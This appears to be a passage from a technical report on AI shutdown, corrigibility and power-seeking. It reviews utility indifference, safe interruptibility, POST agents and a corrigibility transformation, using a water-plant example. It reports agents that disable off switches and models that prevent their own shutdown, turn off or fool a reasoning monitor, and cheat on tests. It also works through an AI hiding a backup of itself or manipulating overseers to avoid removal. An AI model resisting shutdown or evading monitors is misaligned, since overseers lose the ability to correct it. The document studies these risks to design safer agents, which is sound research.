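If the successor picks at random, the hall is worth the average of the three rooms, so it has no advantage over a single place and the preference for keeping options open disappears. The same happens if the successor has a goal unrelated to the robot's, because from the robot's point of view its choice might as well be random. If the successor shares the robot's goal with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random, the share of goals that favor the hall is $1/2 + p/4$.

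Scoring a plan by its removal value therefore weakens the agent's preference for keeping options open only if the agent can't steer its successor toward its own goal and the successor doesn't already share that goal. This scoring also gives the agent an incentive to influence who succeeds it. Replacing a random successor with a like-minded one raises the expected reward from 1/2 to 3/4, as much as the robot would gain by staying in charge. The robot could get the same result by locking the doors to the two worse rooms before it leaves, so that even a random successor could only enter the remaining one.

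The figures change if people take over and we score the outcome by what they want. They pick the room they like best, so the hall is worth 3/4 to them and the cupboard 1/2. A robot trained on that score would learn to leave people with options, which is what most of us would want. But to train it this way, the designers would need a score that reflects people's goals, and Carey and Everitt's notion of caution already faces that difficulty.

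### Robust with the agent or without it

Seeking power is closely related to making plans that survive setbacks. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three things people mean by power. Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity, such as money, energy and other people's decisions. Goal-agnostic power is usefulness for a wide range of goals, which is close to Turner's POWER. Goal-robust power is being well placed to reach one particular goal even if circumstances change.

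They argue that we should expect a capable agent with a distant goal to seek the last of these. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. That person's plan is more robust because it still works if the bus breaks down. Similarly, a chess player who controls the center of the board is ready for many different moves by the opponent.

In both examples, the plan is robust to nearly everything except the loss of the person carrying it out, because it relies on that person to change course when something goes wrong. The taxi money doesn't help if the traveler falls ill and nobody else knows about the flight. Levinstein and Rushing point out that whether a chess position reliably leads to a win depends on the player's abilities, so a strong player's position may be of little use to a beginner who has to finish the game.

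A courier could protect a delivery against closed roads by carrying plenty of cash and three maps, and against the loss of the courier by writing the address clearly on the parcel. An optimizer that treats the courier's presence as certain assigns no value to the label, and will leave it off if writing it takes any time.

Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced AI to try to stay in existence until it has reached its goal, or else to make sure that a successor with the same goal reaches it. An agent that took the possibility of its own removal seriously might therefore make plans that work without it and that people would find very hard to stop. In one of their examples, an AI whose goal is to calculate π seeds the galaxy with hardy microbes that do the calculating, so the plan would continue even if the AI were removed.

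Levinstein and Rushing are less sure that goal-robust power leads to control over resources that people need. A great mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars, but might not spend years getting rich. Being president of the United States helps with many goals but gets in the way of playing professional baseball. The π-calculating AI might want a healthy economy that keeps producing and improving chips more than it wants to own the factories. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25 percent.

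### How much the theorems establish

The most detailed criticism comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI will disempower humanity, though people often cite them in support of that claim. Something can be useful for many goals without an agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare matters too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs will pursue power so strongly that they accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they will avoid shutdown.

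Thorstad seems clearly right on this point, and Turner and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They offer the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense as a conjecture, and say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

Thorstad also objects to counting states, using a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If the robot's cupboard offers nine ways of counting sheep, each with its own random reward, there are twelve final states. Only three of them are beyond the hall, so the hall is best for only 1/4 of goals. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that designers can persuade most agents to retire by giving them a big enough Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent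 would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

The better reply is to accept that second point and consider which differences matter to the agent. An AI whose goal concerns the outside world has little reason to prefer one way of counting sheep to another, but it may care a great deal whether a car is pink or a town has water. An active agent can affect many more of the outcomes that matter to it than one locked in a cupboard can. This reply preserves the tendency, but it requires an assumption about the agent's goals, which the theorems were supposed to let us avoid.

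Swapping the rewards in a goal that favors shutdown produces many goals that don't, but Thorstad's remaining objection is that this doesn't show the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of that person's values favor a crime, but this tells us almost nothing about how the person will behave. Turner and colleagues partly agree, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

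Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer, because their rearranged goals all fit the training the agent received. Thorstad expects broad training to leave less and less room for strange goals, but the evidence offered is fairly thin. It includes answers from the chatbot GPT-4o that it would not give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. GPT-4o was already dated by 2026, and a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence about what it does.

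In an earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also objects that the models treat AIs as wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against it. The paper draws on results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who assumes very little about what an agent wants and finds only three common tendencies: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. All three would give an agent some reason to dislike an unplanned removal, because it hands the remaining choices to someone else.

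Turner and Tadepalli warned in their 2022 paper that a trained agent may not be trying to maximize its reward. Reward changes the agent's decision-making network during training, but the network may come to pursue something quite different from reward. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and expressed regret for resisting a critic who said so early on. The critic had argued that a truly optimal policy for the real world would need infinite computing power, so studying one tells us little about agents we could build. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, such as how many diamonds each plan would produce.

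In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI that runs a water plant is far from having such a chance, so predicting what it will do takes some knowledge of its objective.

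## Agents that plan as if they will never be removed

Most objectives give an agent some reason to avoid removal, so several researchers have looked for objectives and learning rules under which the agent loses nothing by being removed. These usually make the agent ignore the chance of removal when it plans, which leaves it with no motive to resist removal but also no motive to prepare for it.

How much preparation for removal is worth depends on how likely removal is. Let $q$ be the probability that someone removes the water-plant AI once its plan is running. On the invented figures for the two plans, the residents can expect $100-80q$ from plan A, which only the AI can run, and $90-5q$ from plan B, which the staff can run too. Plan B is better for the town whenever $q$ is above 2/15, or about 13 percent. An AI that ignores $q$ will choose plan A even if its removal is nearly certain.

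### Compensating the agent for shutting down

The idea of making an AI indifferent to its own destruction goes back at least to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). In Armstrong's scenario, nobody is quite sure what an AI wants, so a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the slightest hint of defection. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent AI, which would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaved. An AI that didn't care about being destroyed would have no reason to take control of them.

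Soares and colleagues tried to produce this indifference in their model of a shutdown button. The obvious method is to give the agent its normal utility, $U_N$, if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the agent will make sacrifices to prevent a press if the reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. In the second case, it might even do harm deliberately so that the programmers press the button. No fixed reward stays right for long, either, because the agent's prospects change. If an indifferent agent wins the lottery, for example, it then has a lot to lose by shutting down.

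The reward therefore has to change with the agent's situation. If $U_S$ is the utility function that applies after a press, the compensating payment for an agent that has taken the action $a_1$ is

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a_1\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a_1\right]$$

This is whatever the agent would have expected without a press, less what it expects to get from $U_S$ anyway. After a press, the agent receives $U_S$ plus the payment, and the two $U_S$ terms cancel on average. What remains is the expected utility without a press. The agent therefore expects the same amount in both cases, and the probability of a press drops out:

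$$\mathbb{E}\left[U;\,a_1\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a_1\right]$$

Until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes $U_N$ and is sure nobody will press it. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down, because its final action can't change the added utility, which depends only on its earlier action.

The table is an original calculation that applies this formula to the water plant. $U_N$ is the residents' benefit while the AI stays, and $U_S$ is their benefit after it is removed.

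| | AI stays | Removal value | Compensating payment | AI's total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Plan B | 90 | 85 | 5 | 90 |

The compensation added to the AI's score when it is removed from control equals the dependence gap, so it is larger for plans that depend more on the AI. It raises only the score and does not help residents who have to boil their water. With this compensation, the AI chooses plan A whatever the chance of removal. If that chance is 99 percent, the residents can expect about 21 from plan A and 85 from plan B, but the AI still scores the plans at 100 and 90.

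Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this. The agent takes whichever first action does better if the button is not pressed, even if the advantage is tiny and the result of a press would be terrible. In their construction example, it would not accept even the slightest delay to make the heavy machinery stop safely. Designers could write $U_S$ to penalize runaway machinery severely, but the compensation would grow to offset the penalty. Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

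The same cancellation gives the agent an incentive to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. Suppose the agent first builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. The button is then left unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the payment raises the tails case to 10 as well. An agent like this would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed, so whoever took over would mostly inherit failures.

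Carey and Everitt reach the same conclusion about preparation in their model. In that model, utility indifference leads to proper shutdown only if the agent can still obey at its second decision, whatever it did at the first. An agent that has already built machines nobody can stop may be unable to obey. Causal indifference, a later method, does make the agent prepare for a shutdown order while ignoring its own influence on whether the order comes.

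### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Utility indifference requires designers to calculate a compensating reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some ordinary learning algorithms disregard interruptions when learning, without needing such a reward. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going out to fetch one. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay in, even though its owners want it to keep fetching boxes and let them carry it in when it rains.

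Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior, rather than as part of the world it is learning about. During the interruption, a different policy chooses the agent's actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each estimating the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry toward a target, made up of the reward $r$ it just received and an estimate of what the new state $s'$ is worth:

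$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning values the new state by the best action available there, even if the agent then does something else. If a person takes over and steers the robot indoors, the value of having gone out doesn't change. Sarsa instead uses the action that was actually taken next. When that action is part of an interruption, it lowers the value of the state where the interruption happened, and the agent gradually learns to avoid such states. A simple fix is to draw the next action in Sarsa's formula from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced one.

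The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions would prevent that, so the probability of obeying an interruption has to rise gradually toward certainty. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although nobody could ever run such an agent.

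### Walking along the cliff

The cliff-walking grid, a standard textbook example, shows what an agent gives up when it learns this way. The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling, which also sends it back to the start. To keep exploring, it moves in a random direction one time in ten.

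Q-learning settles on the shortest route, 13 steps along the edge. Sarsa learns to keep away from the drop, and its widest detour takes 17 steps. One move in ten is random, and a random move beside the edge has a one in four chance of going over, so the chance of falling is 1 in 40 on each of the ten squares there. By a rough calculation, that makes about 22 percent for the whole walk, an average loss of about 22 points, compared with 4 for the longer route. Q-learning doesn't account for these slips because it values each square as if the best move always follows, so it finds the route that is best for a walker that never slips.

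Suppose another controller may take over from the walker partway along. On the Q-learner's route, the successor starts one square from the edge and falls if it is a fixed routine that happens to step the wrong way. Sarsa's wider route leaves room for a mistake. But Sarsa takes that route because it learns from actions the agent would not have chosen, and the same rule teaches the warehouse robot to stay indoors. An agent that counts the harm of losing control can reduce that harm by preparing well or by keeping control, and nothing in the learning rule makes it choose one over the other.

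Orseau and Armstrong said they had not solved the preparation problem. They gave the example of an agent that is interrupted for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. We would want it not to resist, but also to put its current tasks in order beforehand so that the interruption does as little harm as possible. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

### Overriding the agent's actions

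In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) report experiments that show the conflict between accepting removal and preparing for it. They studied agents whose chosen action isn't always the one carried out. A supervisor may override it, a safety rule may block it, or hardware damage may change it. Their model has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the agent's policy.

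They ran four algorithms on two small grid games. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. After 100 million training steps, the algorithms had learned the following.

| Learning algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
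|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (learns from the action its own policy would choose) | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (learns from the action actually taken) | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy (keeps whichever policies earn the most) | Yes | No |

None of the agents got both games right. The two that left the off switch alone also walked into the whisky, which would make them lose control of their movements, because they planned as if every action they chose would happen. The two that avoided the whisky anticipated losing control, so they also acted to prevent the supervisor from stopping them.

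A designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both games by treating the two events differently. If the training data for the whisky game record the move the agent intended rather than the stumble that followed, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. The designer can leave the supervisor's override out of the model, so that Q-learning ignores it. But removal calls for both treatments. The water-plant AI should ignore its possible removal when deciding whether to interfere with the staff, and take full account of it when deciding what kind of control system to build.

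Researchers had suspected that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a better one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is the first kind but behaves like Q-learning, so Langlois and Everitt concluded that the deciding factor is the exact objective the algorithm satisfies in the long run. The evolution strategy, which looks for the highest total reward, adapts to interventions most thoroughly. In a third environment with a flawed reward, it earned the most by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning misbehaved openly and earned less. Langlois and Everitt considered this preferable because the supervisor could see that the reward was flawed.

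These guarantees cover algorithms that keep tables of values for small worlds. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models with reinforcement learning, so the results for Q-learning may not carry over to language models.

### No preference about how long to run

Another approach changes what the agent prefers. It starts from a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out in detail. The theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care about tampering with its shutdown button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An agent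 that leaves the button alone must therefore have no preference between the two outcomes, or violate one of the assumptions.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is how long the agent runs. Such an agent prefers collecting three coins in ten steps to collecting two coins in ten steps. But it has no preference between either of these and collecting five coins in twenty steps.

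Having no preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit. A POST agent still has no preference after someone adds a sixth coin to the longer run, so nobody has to calculate an exact balancing payment and keep adjusting it.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. A neutral agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. Resisting shutdown usually means giving something up to make a longer run more likely, which a neutral agent therefore won't do.

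The proposal's training method rewards the agent for varying the length of its runs. The agent plays the same level several times without knowing which attempt it is on, and each time it can choose a short or a long run. Its reward is the share it collects of the coins available in a run of that length, so a long run earns no more just for being long. The reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version with two attempts and a 10 percent cut for repetition, an agent that collects every available coin but always chooses the same length gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it instead chooses each length at random with equal odds, it gets 1.95 on average, because it repeats itself only half the time. In small grid worlds, agents trained with such a reward have learned to pick lengths more or less at random while still collecting most of the coins.

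A neutral agent's choice at the water plant depends on what its utility covers. POST lets it compare the two plans for a run of a given length. If the AI stays, plan A scores 100 and plan B 90. If someone removes it early, plan A scores 20 and plan B 85, provided that the utility of a short run includes what happens to the residents afterwards. To choose a plan, the AI has to combine these comparisons without using the actual probabilities. If it gives the two lengths equal, fixed weights, plan A scores 60 and plan B 87.5, so the AI builds the system that the staff can run, even if the chance of removal is one in a million. With a weight below 2/15 on early removal, it would choose plan A, even if removal were almost certain.

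This calculation is original to this report and assumes fixed weights, but it suggests that neutrality is more promising here than utility indifference. A neutral agent can prepare for shutdown without trying to affect whether it happens, but only if its utility covers what happens afterward. In the grid-world training, the agent's score counts only the coins it collects before the run ends. If the water-plant AI learned from a score that stopped at its removal, it would gain nothing from leaving the staff a system they could use.

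Hudson objects that a POST agent, because it ignores probabilities, treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. An agent with a one in a million chance of surviving might therefore spend significant effort planning for that case. Hudson also warns of a loss of performance, and Thorstad argues more broadly that the proposed technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models considerably less useful.

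Neutrality also doesn't ensure that an agent builds only subagents that people can shut down, which is hard to guarantee. But a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was building, so people would have a reasonable chance of noticing and stepping in.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns any ordinary goal into a version that accepts updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal that people request through an approved channel, and shutdown counts as one. The method first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without giving anything up. The agent then has no reason to spend effort preventing requests, so it resists only through a single yes-or-no choice. The designers then make refusing unattractive.

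Each action now has two versions, $a_0$, which refuses any update, and $a_1$, which accepts it. The new reward for taking version $i$ in state $s$ is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

where $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the value of the action under the original goal $G$ if the agent refuses updates and continues to pursue $G$. The last term adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The agent also becomes short-sighted, in that it maximizes only this immediate reward, which already contains an estimate of the long-term consequences. Accepting an update therefore never costs it anything. Disabling the request channel usually takes some time or effort, and the reward for doing that is lower.

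Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same actions as the original until someone requests an update. The transformation does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so doesn't set back its goal, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the update channel always sets it back. An extension also penalizes building other agents that resist updates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

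For the water plant, with a bonus of 1, the rewards are as follows.

| | Refuses removal | Accepts removal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 101 |
| Plan B | 90 | 91 |

The AI chooses plan A and leaves without protest when asked. It calculates each value as if it had refused to leave and were still running the plant, so it never counts the 20 that the residents would be left with.

Designers could add the missing concern to the original goal. If that goal also gave half a point for every point of service the staff could provide on their own, plan A would score 110 and plan B 132.5. The transformation would preserve this ranking, and the AI would prepare for a handover while calculating as though it would never happen. The same addition would work with utility indifference. The addition requires someone to keep measuring, while the AI is still in charge, how well the staff could cope without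 it.

### Testing the transformation

Hudson's first experiment used a grid in which the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile had a 90 percent chance of triggering a shutdown signal, one through the approved channel and the other outside it. Buttons elsewhere on the grid could turn off either tile. The agent was meant to block the unapproved signal and accept the approved one.

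With both tiles active, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89 percent of 64 training runs, which is nearly every time the signal came. Standard agents accepted it in 6 percent, and giving agents a large reward for accepting raised this only to 9 percent. Agents that had no way to refuse never accepted in this setting, and in 62.5 percent of runs they learned to turn off the approved tile. When that tile was already off, the agents trained on the transformed goal reached the goal in every run, so the change hadn't made them less capable.

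In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was scarce, 95 percent of the transformed agents accepted an update, compared with 5 percent of standard agents and 74 percent of those that received a large reward for accepting. The new policy is a real successor, but Hudson measured whether the agent accepted the update and what it picked, not how good a position it left for the new policy.

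The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, as the original goal required.

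The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid results. Hudson put the transformation in the models' instructions instead of training them on it, and the instructions explicitly told them not to disable the monitor. Much of the fall from 73 to 1 percent may therefore just be the models following that instruction. Hudson suggests that training on the transformed goal would probably teach the behavior more robustly.

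### How current models react to shutdown

Tests of whether language models resist shutdown have given mixed results, and researchers disagree about what they show. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, prevented the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some leading systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained exactly how to comply, which suggests that the models were confused about which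 instruction came first. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's study covered a single harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. Even perfect compliance would have shown little about how well a model prepares for removal, because the problems were separate and a shutdown left no unfinished work for anyone to take over.

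## Training an agent to expect a takeover

An agent that ignores removal has no reason to prepare for it. An alternative is to include removal in the training. At random moments the training program gives control to a successor, and the agent's score keeps running until the successor has finished. The agent then loses points for any problems it leaves behind, but it also has a reason to stay in control. Most of the difficulty is in removing that incentive while keeping the penalty.

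### Counting what happens afterwards

Suppose that after every step the successor takes over with probability $p$ and keeps control for good. The best score the agent can expect from state $s$ is then

$$W(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma(1-p)\,W(s')+\gamma p\,V^{\sigma}(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action $a$. The middle term covers the case where the agent carries on, and the last term the case where the successor inherits $s'$. In effect, the agent earns a bonus at every step for leaving things in a state that the successor could use. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the same objective is a weighted average of the removal values at every possible moment:

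$$J_p(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}p(1-p)^{t-1}R_t(\pi,\sigma)$$

This derivation and the calculations below for the houseplant robot and the water plant are original to this report. We can call the formula the takeover objective. Designers can use it without knowing $V^{\sigma}$ in advance, because the training program can run the successor after the takeover and add up the rewards.

The houseplant robot shows the effect. A cactus is worth 8 with or without the robot. A fern is worth 10 if the robot waters it forever, but only 2.71 from the day the robot goes. With a daily chance $p$ of removal, the fern is worth

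$$\frac{1+2.44\,p}{0.1+0.9\,p}$$

which falls below 8 once $p$ passes about 4 percent. A robot trained on the takeover objective therefore buys the cactus if it expects to last less than about three and a half weeks on average.

### Ending the reward at removal

A simpler method is to stop counting reward when the agent loses control. The last term of the formula disappears, leaving an ordinary problem with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-p)$. The fern then scores higher than the cactus at every value of $p$, because less time in control reduces both totals by the same proportion.

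The agent does learn to favor quick rewards. Suppose the robot also grows tomatoes, worth 1 if it picks them green today and 2 if it picks them ripe in five days. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.18. If there is a 20 percent daily chance of removal and reward stops at removal, waiting is worth only 0.39, so the robot picks them green. Under the takeover objective, waiting is still worth 1.18 if the owner can pick the tomatoes after the robot has gone. If nobody would pick them, waiting is worth 0.39 and picking early makes sense.

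Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied agents whose reward stops in this way. Their examples include a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. The observer adds up hidden costs for the things the agent does, and at step $h$ ends the episode with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1+\dots+c_h-b)}}$$

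where the $c$'s are the costs so far and $b$ sets how patient the observer is. If $b$ is 4, for instance, the chance at a given step is about 2 percent when the costs add up to nothing and 50 percent when they add up to 4. A cost can also be negative, so good driving can make up for an earlier mistake. After termination the agent collects nothing for the rest of the episode.

The agent has to infer the costs from when the observer stops it. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that it can infer the cost of each action in each state separately, because every step when the observer does nothing is also evidence. Their practical algorithm trains several networks to estimate the costs, uses the lowest estimate, and discounts future reward more heavily as termination becomes more likely. On simplified Atari games and a driving game, it did considerably better than methods that only penalized termination.

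A car trained this way should become more comfortable to ride in, since it keeps getting reward by pleasing the passenger. But its position when the passenger grabs the wheel doesn't affect its reward.

In a follow-up, *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025), the outcome after a takeover does count. A person can take over for a fixed number of steps at a fixed penalty, and the aim is the highest combined total for agent and person. However, the agent's policy is fixed, and only the person learns. The study showed 160 participants five sample drives by a simulated highway car, built to drive well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost, then asked in which of two paused scenes they would take the wheel. Participants who saw samples chosen to make the car's behavior predictable did better than those who saw less informative ones.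 Such samples help the person decide when to take over. Training the car as well, on the same combined total, would come close to the takeover objective.

### The price of staying in control

In the water-plant example, removal is a single event, and $p$ is the chance that it happens at any point after the plan starts. Only the AI can run plan A, while the staff can also run plan B. An AI trained on the takeover objective chooses plan B when $p$ is above about 13 percent, which is also when plan B is better for the town. In general, the threshold between two plans is the difference in their value while the AI stays, divided by the difference in their dependence gaps.

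Designers can set a higher $p$ in training than they expect in use, as insurance. If they train at 20 percent and the real chance is 1 percent, the AI builds plan B and the town gets about 90 on average, compared with about 99 under plan A.

All of this assumes that the AI can't change $p$. Suppose it can block removal at some loss to the service, perhaps by spending money meant for pipes on a hidden backup of itself. At a 20 percent chance of removal, the best it can do honestly is 89, from plan B. If it blocks removal and runs plan A, it gets 100 minus the loss, so it does better by blocking removal whenever the loss is below 11.

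| Chance of removal | Plan A | Plan B | Most the AI would pay to rule out removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 10% | 92 | 89.5 | 8 |
| 20% | 84 | 89 | 11 |
| 50% | 60 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

If blocking removal lowers the score by 10, the score is 90, compared with 89 without blocking, but the residents gain only if the score is right. People may want to remove an AI because they have found that its score is wrong, and an AI that blocks removal also prevents them from correcting it.

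The AI's incentive to prevent its removal shrinks once plan B is in place. For any plan already under way, the AI gains $p$ times the dependence gap by ruling out removal. When $p$ is 20 percent, that gain is 16 for plan A and 1 for plan B. An AI that has made itself easy to replace has little to gain by resisting replacement, so the most dangerous time is before it has chosen a plan. If the successor would do better than the AI, the gap is negative and the AI gains by getting itself removed.

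If a training program decides takeovers at random, it never rewards the AI for blocking them, because nothing in the simulation can affect when they happen. The AI may still try to block them in a real plant, where removal depends on people and switches it could influence. In Langlois and Everitt's grid games, the agents that learned to avoid losing control of their movements were the same ones that disabled the off switch.

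### Fixing the chance of removal

One repair is to have the AI plan for removal at a fixed probability that it cannot change. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) explains this idea, called causal indifference, with a three-sided die. On one rare result, an invisible mechanism stops the shutdown button from going down. On another, equally rare, another mechanism presses the button automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI's utility counts only when one of the two mechanisms is active, and then pushing or guarding the button makes no difference. The AI therefore has no reason to do either, but it has a reason to prepare for both results.

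The same objective can be written with interventions. If $B$ is a press of the button, $U_a$ the normal utility and $U_b$ the utility that applies after a press, the AI maximizes

$$q\,\mathbb{E}\left[U_a\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{not }B)\right]+(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U_b\mid\mathrm{do}(B)\right]$$

where the designers choose the weight $q$.

Carey and Everitt analyze a version that gives the two halves equal weight and intervenes on the human's request. Their utility for the shutdown half is $-k$ if the AI or any subagent is still running after the request, and 0 otherwise. This makes the AI avoid building machines it can't stop, whereas utility indifference does not. But the score depends only on whether everything is off, so it is the same whether the plant is left in ruins or in good order.

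Replacing that utility with the residents' benefit creates a new problem. The table shows the AI's score under each rule, with $k$ set to 1,000.

| What the AI does | Published rule | Residents' benefit | Benefit and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, leaves when asked | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Plan B, leaves when asked | 90 | 175 | 175 |
| Plan A, refuses to leave | −900 | 200 | −800 |

Under the published rule, the AI chooses plan A and leaves when asked. If only the residents' benefit counts, it chooses plan A but ignores the request, because the intervention fixes what people ask for, not whether the AI complies. If the score includes both the residents' benefit and a penalty for ignoring the request, the AI builds plan B and leaves, provided the penalty is above 25. If designers instead intervene on the removal itself, the score becomes the takeover objective with $p$ fixed, and money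 spent on blocking removal is wasted.

Holding the probability fixed also has drawbacks. Taylor points out that the AI acts as if the button were unrelated to people's intentions, so it will accept bets that make sense only if that were true. Suppose the water-plant AI uses a fixed 20 percent, and the mayor announces that the town will replace it on Friday. The AI would still sell a ticket for 21 points that pays the buyer 100 if the AI is removed. With a weight of 10 percent, it would keep building plan A until Friday.

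Taylor's second problem is more worrying. Half of the AI's utility comes from cases in which the button fails. In some of those cases, people have tried to press the button and will then try something more drastic, such as bombs. The AI wants to prevent this, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand. At the water plant, it might try to influence whoever has the key to the main breaker. Taylor traced both problems to the AI ignoring most of what will actually happen, and was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid them.

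Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce an agent that is obedient, keeps people vigilant and is cautious. But the proof assumes that the best policies under the objective are already cautious and already keep people vigilant. In a counterexample, manipulating a person earns the agent a little extra reward and may stop that person from requesting a shutdown they want. A causally indifferent agent manipulates the person, because it gives no weight to the effect on the request. The person's average utility is then −1/4, which is lower than they would get from a shutdown.

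### A floor under the removal value

Carey and Everitt's own proposal, the fourth algorithm in their paper, avoids probabilities of removal altogether. The agent maximizes whatever reward the designers choose, but only over policies that meet three constraints:

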